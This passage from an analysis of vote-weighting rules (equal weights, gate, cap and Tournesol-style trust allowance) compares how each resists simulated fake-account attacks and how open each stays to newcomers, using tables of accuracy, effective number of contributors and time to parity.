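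The gate admits anyone with a score of at least 0.5. The cap limits weights to 0.6, so established contributors count twice as much as newcomers. The last column uses Tournesol's allowance, with the established contributors fully trusted and everyone else untrusted.

For the simulated attacks, fake accounts with the newcomers' score all vote for the wrong answer. Assuming honest voters err independently and a coin toss settles ties, the chance of a correct result is:

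| Fake accounts | Equal weights | Gate | Cap | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 94.5% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.2% |
| 5 | 64.9% | 94.5% | 84.9% | 91.5% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 94.5% | 38.2% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 51.0% |

Without an attack, the gate performs worst because it discards the newcomers' answers. The allowance does better than the gate against up to three fakes and worse against four or more. If every attack used five fakes, the allowance would still be better unless attackers targeted more than 56% of votes. With 100 fakes per attack, that threshold falls to 8%. The allowance is weak here because there are only four trusted voters, with a combined weight of 4 against an allowance of 2.4.

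The gate's steady 94.5% is also misleading, because these fake accounts don't try to pass it. Suppose each right answer to a check raises an account's score by 0.05. Five fakes that each gave four right answers would pass the gate and win every vote. If they each gave six right answers and reached the cap, the capped vote would still be correct 38.2% of the time. The allowance would stay at 91.5%, because accounts gain trust there through vouches, not answers. An operator should therefore simulate attacks with established accounts as well as new ones.

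The other measures describe how open the system is when nobody is attacking it. The *effective number of contributors* is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of contributors if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one person has nearly all the weight. *Time to parity* is how long a good newcomer takes to reach the weight of an established contributor.

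| Measure | Equal weights | Gate | Cap | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of contributors | 10 | 4 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| Newcomers' share of weight | 60% | 0% | 43% | 38% |
| Time to parity | None | 4 right answers in a row | 6 right answers in a row | 8 vouches |
| Correlation of weight with checked accuracy | Undefined | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

For the cap, the effective number is (4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3)² / (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.3²) = 17.64 / 1.98 = 8.9. The eight vouches must come from fully trusted people who vouch for nobody else.

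A high effective number isn't always a good sign, because it counts accounts, not people. Under equal weights, one person who added ten fake accounts to ten real ones would raise it from 10 to 20 while controlling half the votes.

The correlation is the same for the last three rules because each uses only two weights and divides the contributors in the same way. It tests whether the score behind the rule is good. With only ten people, the result is very uncertain, with a standard 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Before relying on it, an operator would need to check many more contributors, including newcomers whose work the system currently ignores.
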